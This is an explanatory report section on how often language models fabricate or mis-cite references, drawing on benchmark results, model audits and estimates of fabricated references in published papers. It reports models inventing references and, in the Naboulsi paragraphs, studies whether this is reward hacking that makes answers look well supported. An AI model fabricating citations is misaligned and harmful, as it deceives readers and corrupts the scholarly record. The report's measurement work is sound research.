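Once every reference leads to a real paper, the main question is whether it is the right paper. *ReCite* tested systems on 200 paragraphs from recent computer science papers with the citations removed. Each system had to decide where citations belonged and which papers to cite. The table gives precision, the share of a system's citations that were correct. In the last column, a citation counts as correct only if both its position and the paper are right.

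| System | Right position | Right position and paper |
|---|---|---|
| ReCite (4 billion parameters) | 89.9% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.0% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 68.6% | 28.1% |
| Claude Code, running Mimo-V2.5-Pro | 25.5% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | 35.3% | 9.0% |

ReCite did best, even though DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 400 times as many parameters. But ReCite was the only system trained specifically for the task, on thousands of papers from similar conferences. GPT-5.1-Chat scored low partly because it placed citations where the original papers had none.

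Even ReCite chose the expected paper for only about 44% of the citations it placed correctly (39.2 / 89.9). Galactica's largest model reached 36.6% in a similar test, where it was given the citation positions and recalled the papers from memory. The tests used different papers, so comparing these figures doesn't show how much searching helps. They do suggest that finding the one paper an author had in mind remains difficult even when a model can't fabricate references.

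A different paper can be a good citation, so a citation counted as a miss in this test may still support the claim. To avoid unsupported citations, ReCite checks whether each candidate supports the claim and searches again with new terms if none does. But it checks only a candidate's title, abstract and other catalogue details, so it can't confirm a claim that rests on a table or paragraph in the body of the paper.

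Human citations are an imperfect standard. *How Are Citations Wrong?* estimates from manual checks that 25.4% of citations misrepresent their source and 11.9% do so seriously. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) cites a 2017 review by Mogull, which put the rate at 14.5% across 15 studies and found that most errors were serious. A system that perfectly reproduced its training examples would therefore include a fair number of unsupported citations, and a test that rewards agreement with the original authors would count them as correct.

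### Wrong details and dead links

When a search tool leaves the model to write the reference itself, errors in the details remain common. Rao and Callison-Burch found that these fields were correct in the following shares of entries, before any correction with clibib:

| Field | Popular papers | Little-cited papers | Very recent papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 97.3% | 90.4% | 79.8% |
| Year | 98.7% | 88.3% | 67.0% |
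| DOI | 90.0% | 73.0% | 52.2% |
| Pages | 93.2% | 74.9% | 41.4% |

A wrong DOI is either a dead link or a link to something other than the cited paper. Across all papers, 75.5% of DOIs were correct, 16.0% were missing, and about 8.5% were present but wrong. At most about 8.5% were therefore dead links in this test, since many wrong DOIs lead to another paper or another version of the same one. A missing DOI is inconvenient but doesn't mislead the reader.

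Consulting more sources did not guarantee better references. GPT-5 typically consulted 50 sources for each entry and got 81.4% of fields right, while Gemini 3 Flash typically consulted eight and got 88.9% right. The models use different search tools, which may matter more than the number of sources.

### Combining memory and search

A model trained to cite from memory could still be useful when a search goes badly. Huang and colleagues tested this with their actively trained 7B model and the set of newly written documents. They compared memory alone, search alone and two combinations. Both combinations include a model trained with good and poor search results, which can use either its memory or the documents. In the *fallback* method, the system answers from five retrieved documents and uses this model only if it rates them insufficient. In the *joint* method, this model answers every question.

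The good search used dense retrieval. The poor search took 80% of its documents from keyword search, which worked much worse on this collection. The table shows how often the answers were correct.

| Method | Poor search | Good search |
|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Search alone | 19.8% | 62.2% |
| Fallback | 32.9% | 62.5% |
| Joint | 36.1% | 59.2% |
| Perfect choice between memory and search | 41.8% | 70.5% |

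With good search, memory added almost nothing. The fallback method beat search alone by 0.3 points, and the joint method did slightly worse. With poor search, the joint method was right nearly twice as often as search alone and also beat memory alone. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern for citation quality. Memory beat search only when search was poor, and combining the two generally worked best.

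The last row shows what a system could achieve if it always chose correctly between its memory and the search. With good search, neither combination came close to that result. On 8.3% of the questions, memory was right and search was wrong, but the fallback method answered only 6.0% of those correctly. It almost always relied on the documents, which was sensible because search was right and memory wrong on 38.6% of the questions.

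The comparison may overstate the value of memorising documents. The joint model had trained on poor search results, whereas the search-only system had just three examples in its prompt. Some of the joint model's advantage could come from having learned to ignore irrelevant documents. Testing a search-only model with the same training would show how much the memorised documents contribute.

Huang and colleagues estimate that, once a model is trained, answering with retrieved documents takes about 130 times as many input tokens per question as answering from memory. A company that handles many questions about a fixed collection might therefore save money by training a model on it. For a collection that grows every day, such as the scientific literature, a search index is easier to keep up to date.

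## Counts of fabricated references in model output and published papers

Researchers count fabricated references either by asking models for references and looking them up, or by searching the reference lists of published papers for works that don't exist. Audits of models that cite from memory usually report fabrication rates in the tens of percent. In most collections of published papers, the estimated share of references that are fabricated is well below 1%.

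### Early audits of ChatGPT

The usual baseline comes from Walters and Wilder's *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023). They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. Among the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had substantive errors, such as a wrong volume or page number. So about 26% of all GPT-3.5's references and 62% of GPT-4's were real and had no such errors.

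Walters and Wilder also pooled six earlier studies of ChatGPT and found that 51% of the combined 732 references did not exist. The rate ranged from 17% in a medical study to 94% in a geography study with only 18 references.

Later audits found very different fabrication rates, even for the same model. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write reviews on three psychiatric disorders, and 35 of its 176 references (19.9%) did not exist. The rate was 6% for major depression but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, which are less familiar subjects. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, GPT-4o suggested 274,000 references for 10,000 papers in a much larger audit, and only 40% to 50% of those references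 existed.

The task probably explains much of this gap. A model that has to supply missing citations in someone else's paper can't limit itself to works it can cite accurately, as it could when writing its own review.

### Ten models and two matching rules

Naser's 2026 audit, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, compares ten commercial models on 101 topics in four fields. Naser asked each model for the most influential papers on a topic and, separately, for the most significant advances from 2020 to 2025. Naser made every request three times, and the models had no search tool. Naser doesn't report the sampling temperature.

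Software searched Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar for each reference and scored the best match out of 100, with up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. The strict rule requires 80 points and the looser one 65.

| Model | No match, strict rule | No match, looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
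| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

Across all ten models, 41.7% of the references fail the strict rule and 17.4% fail the looser one. A reference with the exact title of a real paper, half of its authors and the wrong year scores 70 points, so the strict rule counts it as hallucinated. The looser rule comes closer to counting works that don't exist.

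The choice of rule also changes how some models compare. GPT-5-nano does far better than the older GPT-4o-mini under the strict rule but slightly worse under the looser one. Newer models don't always do better, since Claude Haiku 4.5 does worse than its predecessor under both rules.

The strict rates were 26.6% for language processing and AI, 39.4% for biomedicine, 41.8% for climate and environmental science, and 50.1% for structural engineering. Naser suggests that training data contain far more AI literature, which is mostly free online, than structural engineering literature, which appears mainly in subscription journals.

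All of these rates probably understate how often the models fabricate references from memory, because Naser's total of 69,557 references includes replies to prompts that supplied a list of papers and told the model to choose five. The numbers of topics and replies imply that each model received about 606 prompts with a list and 606 without. A model that gave five papers for each list and eight for each request from memory (the minimum Naser asked for) would give 7,878 references, and GPT-4o-mini gave 7,824. If about 3,000 of GPT-4o-mini's references were real papers from the lists, 74% of the others failed the strict rule and 27% failed the looser one.

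GPT-5-mini gave only 3,555 references in total, so perhaps only about 500 came from memory. If so, its low fabrication rate mostly reflects the supplied lists and is poor evidence that the model cites only when it is confident.

The mixture would also explain why the failure rates for both periods are higher than the overall 41.7%. Naser reports that 74.1% of references failed when the prompt asked for recent advances and 55.0% when it asked for influential papers, so the overall figure must include references from other prompts. All ten models did worse on recent papers, which makes the direction of the difference between the two prompts more trustworthy than its size.

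### What happens when nobody asks for references

Naser's control prompts asked the models to explain a topic and included the instruction "Do NOT cite specific papers, authors, or references". None of the 3,030 answers contained a formal reference. Naser concludes that requests to cite induce fabrication and that it is not an intrinsic tendency of the models. However, the result shows that the models follow the instruction, not what they do when a prompt doesn't mention references.

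In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) had twelve open-weight models answer 900 questions about US court cases, scientific papers and medical research. Three were base models, and nine had further training as assistants. Software looked up each reference in five databases, and a language model with web search rechecked those that failed.

With no added instructions, 39.5% of the assistant models' answers contained at least one fabricated reference. The share was 47.1% when the prompt asked for a longer answer and 68.9% when it asked for at least two references. Asking for references therefore increases fabrication, and longer answers explain only part of the increase. Another part comes from the larger number of references, since each one could be fabricated. When Naboulsi adjusted for that number, the effect shrank considerably but did not disappear.

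The 39.5% rate is an imperfect measure of unprompted citing, though. The questions concerned particular papers and cases, so even the neutral wording may have prompted a reference. A third of the questions also had no correct answer, so any reference given in reply was a fabrication.

By contrast, permission to admit uncertainty cut the share of answers with any reference from 67.7% to 31.9% across the twelve models.

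Naboulsi ran every model at a temperature of zero, so random sampling can't have caused these fabrications. This is the clearest evidence from any of the audits that greedy decoding doesn't eliminate fabricated references. Naboulsi tested no higher temperature for comparison, so the results don't show how much temperature mattered in Galactica's demo.

Naboulsi's experiment tested whether training rewards fake references because they make an answer look well supported. On questions about obscure works, the estimated share of answers with a fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in fully trained ones. But base models seldom cited anything, and Naboulsi's prediction that the rise would be steepest for obscure works was wrong. The models may simply have learned to do what the user asks. Naboulsi considers the reward explanation possible but unproven.

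### One missing reference, 26 models

In a narrower test, Topaz and colleagues took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models to supply it. The models came out between March 2023 and May 2026 and had no web search. The team searched four indexes for every title the models gave and reviewed near matches by hand.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, at 10.2%, and the small model Ministral 3B had the highest, at 98.4%. But Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of requests, and it fabricated 21.3% of the references it did give. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever declined and fabricated 13.0%. Which of the two is better depends on whether the user prefers no reference to a false one.

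Newer models show modest improvement. The five models first released in 2026 fabricated references in 35.3% of their responses, compared with 55.4% for all models tested, and got every field right in 31.8%. Among each developer's models, the smallest found the fewest real papers. Llama 4 Scout named a real paper with a working identifier in 2.2% of responses, while the larger Llama 4 Maverick did so in 36.5%.

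Finding a real paper and describing it correctly turned out to be different skills:

| Model | Real paper with a working identifier | Authors correct in those references |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 47.1% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.4% | 21.6% |

Most of the references with author errors had the correct first author but made-up co-authors. Checking only the titles would not catch any of these errors.

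The choice of passages may have raised the fabrication rates. In 50 of the 69 passages, the removed reference was a fabrication that had appeared in print. Topaz and colleagues chose these passages to see whether the same text would lead models to fabricate again. But if a claim's original reference was fabricated, there may be no real paper that fits the claim for a model to recall.

The test also can't separate the effects of the models from those of their settings. Topaz and colleagues used two temperatures where the developer allowed it and the default elsewhere, and their published rates combine the results. Audits with fixed prompts often have this weakness. They can show that one product fabricates more than another, but not whether the cause is the weights, the temperature or later training.

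### Audits with search switched on

Models with a search tool fabricate references much less often. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (Hell, Vovk and colleagues, 2026), students asked three mid-2025 systems, all with online search, for literature on eight research projects. The team checked the 641 references that human experts had not picked and found 22 fabrications (3%), 21 from Gemini and one from ChatGPT-4o. ChatGPT Deep Research produced none. In July 2026, the team repeated one project with ChatGPT Pro 5.5, and all 40 references they checked were correct in every field.

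The 3% may be too low because of the order in which Hell and colleagues checked each reference. They tried the DOI first, then the link, and searched for the title only if both failed. An invented title with the DOI of an unrelated paper therefore counts as a real paper with wrong details. Such combinations were common in the psychiatric reviews that GPT-4o wrote without this kind of search, where 21 of the 33 DOIs attached to fabricated references led to unrelated articles.

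In the physics study, 54 references had a DOI or link that led to a paper with a different title, first author, year and journal. Some may be real papers with a wrong DOI, but if all 54 were fabricated, the overall fabrication rate would be 12%.

Models fabricate even less when the prompt contains the papers to choose from. In the first round of experiments in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), no model took more than 1.2% of its references, on average, from outside the supplied set. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the highest strict rate in Naser's audit, averaged 0.36%.

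### An estimate from 111 million references

Counting fabrications in published papers is harder, because most references are real and no index lists every real work. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. They narrowed the references down in four steps:

1. Software extracted the title of each reference and searched for it in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of references.
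2. GPT-4o-mini picked out entries that were probably not academic works, and the team excluded them. That left 2.33% unmatched.
3. The team extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search, which left 1.54%.
4. A lookup in Google Scholar cleared any title with a matching record, or with consistent signs that several papers had cited it.

Many references that fail all four steps are still real. They may come from a small journal that no index covers, or the software may have garbled the title. Zhao and colleagues therefore don't label any single reference as fabricated. They measure how far the unmatched rate has risen above its level before language models came into wide use. In simplified form:

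estimated fabrications = references × (unmatched rate now − unmatched rate before)

Suppose 0.8% of references went unmatched before 2023 and 1.2% do now. Among a million new references, 12,000 are unmatched, but only the 4,000 above the earlier rate count as fabricated.

The unmatched rate was fairly stable until late 2022 and rose most steeply from mid-2024. The estimates for August 2025, the last month in the data, were:

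| Collection | References examined, 2020–2025 | Estimated share fabricated | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computing preprints) | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science and law preprints) | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journal articles) | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

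The estimate of 146,932 fabricated references in 2025 assumes that these trends continued to the end of the year. It also depends on PubMed Central, which supplies almost two-thirds of the August total. The team examined only a 10% sample of that collection, so it must have scaled the number up about tenfold. The SSRN number looks low, because at a fabrication rate of 1.91%, an average month's references would contain around 7,500 fabrications. The records for the newest manuscripts may have been incomplete.

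### What could make the estimate wrong

Subtracting the old rate removes false alarms from gaps in the indexes only if the gaps stay the same size. If indexes have fallen behind as the number of papers has grown, or if authors now cite more works that indexes don't cover, the estimate will include some real references.

Zhao and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. The rise appears in all four collections, although they use different formats and extraction methods. On arXiv, it is larger in subfields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same relationship holds across individual papers. This evidence isn't decisive, because a fast-moving subfield could have both more AI writing and more unindexed work, but it seems unlikely that such a coincidence would occur in every collection.

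Other features of the method lower the estimate. The method checks only titles, so a reference with a real title and invented co-authors passes. The Google Scholar step can also accept a fabricated reference if enough papers have copied it. It would probably have accepted the false reference that Aaron Tay traced, which had 43 Google Scholar citations.

A smaller study with manual checks gives a rough idea of how well this kind of subtraction works. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of three leading language-processing conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. It checked only references that mention arXiv or an ACL venue, where index coverage is good. Software flagged a reference if no title in the databases was at least 90% similar, and the researchers then searched for the work by hand.

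The software flagged 2,950 papers, but the team confirmed a fabrication in only 295, so 90% were false alarms, even in a field with unusually good indexes. Only 5% of papers with one flagged reference contained a confirmed fabrication, while all ten papers with nine or more flagged references did.

The share of flagged papers rose 3.8 points, from 14.3% in 2024 to 18.1% in 2025, but the share with a confirmed fabrication rose only 2.3 points, from 0.28% to 2.59%. Subtracting the 2024 flagged rate from the 2025 rate would therefore have overstated the confirmed increase by about 60%. The error in the larger study could be smaller, because Zhao and colleagues filtered their references more thoroughly and Sakai and colleagues gave authors the benefit of the doubt. Still, the comparison suggests that 146,932 is an estimate that could be too high or too low, not a firm minimum.

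### Conference papers

Sakai and colleagues confirmed fabricated references in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. Of these, 154 were from EMNLP 2025, the last conference in the study, and made up 3.7% of that conference's papers. More than 100 of the 154 were in the main conference or its companion volume, Findings, so the problem extended beyond workshops.

Some of the references should have looked suspicious to any reader, such as one in a 2025 paper with the note "Anticipated for NeurIPS 2024". Most were harder to spot, because about two-thirds of the affected papers had only one or two flagged references in an otherwise ordinary list. The team stopped checking a paper after the first confirmed fabrication, so the study gives the number of affected papers but not the number of false references.

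Kim and colleagues report that the company GPTZero found fabricated references in 53 of 4,841 accepted papers (1.1%) at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference. This rate may be lower than EMNLP's 3.7% because the methods differed. Kim and colleagues also report that another conference, ICLR 2026, used an automated checker with a significant false-alarm rate and rejected submissions with confirmed fabrications.

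### Two very different counts of PubMed Central

Topaz and colleagues published a separate audit of biomedical papers as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to a University of Eastern Finland news release, the team checked 2.5 million articles in PubMed Central's open-access collection from January 2023 to February 2026 and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. In one article, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

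Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of articles with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many fabrications in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone as the *Lancet* team found in three years. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), the *Lancet* team kept only references with a PubMed number, which excluded 23% of the 125.6 million. This is probably the main reason for the difference.

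A work that doesn't exist has no PubMed number, so the *Lancet* audit could detect a fabricated reference only if it carried another paper's number. Most fabrications probably had no number and fell into the excluded 23%, along with many real books, reports and papers from other fields. The count is therefore a minimum, and probably a very low one, but each case in it has a visible mismatch between a title and a number. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues covers far more kinds of reference but can't identify individual fabrications.

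The trend in the *Lancet* audit is more useful than its total. If the share of fabricated references with a false PubMed number stayed about the same, the tenfold rise in affected articles is real, even though the audit misses most cases. Changes in how models or publishers supply PubMed numbers could still distort the trend.

### How often people get references wrong

Human authors also make many citation errors, but mostly of a different kind. *Bibliometric Analysis and a Call for Increased Rigor in Citing Scientific Literature* cites an error rate of 25% for medical journals, with about half of the errors serious. These are mainly unsupported citations or secondary errors, in which the author credits a paper for a finding from another source.

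Error rates also vary widely between cited papers. The same article found errors in 12.3% of the citations to 19 papers from one laboratory. For another paper from that laboratory, on folic acid in food, the error rate was 70%, and many of the citing authors reported the opposite of its findings or left out part of them.

Unsupported citations are far more common in published work than fabricated references. At a serious error rate of around 12%, a medical article with 40 references contains about five seriously misleading ones. At a fabrication rate of 0.27%, only about one such article in nine contains a fabricated reference. But the two rates measure different things, so we can't conclude from them that models cite more accurately than people. A fair comparison would check whether the real works that models cite support the claims attached to them. Neither Topaz and colleagues nor Naser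 tested this.

There is no good count of how often people invented whole references before language models. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the earlier rate of unmatched references comes mostly from bad formatting and missing index entries. The *Lancet* rate for 2023, one article in 2,828, already includes some AI use and misses references without a PubMed number. The true human rate is probably very low, since someone who has read a paper has little reason to invent its title.

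### From a false reference back to its source

Counts of fabricated references in published papers can't show how often models fabricate, because nobody knows how many references came from a model or how many fabricated ones authors removed. Suppose models fabricate 20% of the references they supply. If authors check nothing, a fabrication rate of 0.27% in published articles means that models supplied about 1.4% of all references. If authors catch nine out of ten fabrications, the same rate means that models supplied about 14%.

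Last authors on arXiv papers with apparently fabricated references had published 62% fewer earlier papers than last authors on comparable papers, and small teams had higher rates of such references than large teams. Zhao and colleagues also found that the false references tend to be spread over many papers, with a few in each. This pattern is more consistent with authors accepting a few suggestions without checking them than with a few people generating entire papers.

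Editors and moderators remove only a small share of fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through journal publication and report that 85.3% of the fabrications remained. In the *Lancet* audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected articles.

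A false reference in a paper doesn't prove that its author used a language model. Badalova and Mayr note that paper mills (businesses that sell fake research papers) and deliberate manipulation could also account for some of the *Lancet* cases. Honest authors can also copy a fabricated reference from a database. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for "Distraction-based attack prompts: An effective jailbreaking method for LLMs", supposedly from ACL 2024. The conference published no such paper, but at least two real papers cite it, and their authors may have copied the entry without asking a model for a reference.
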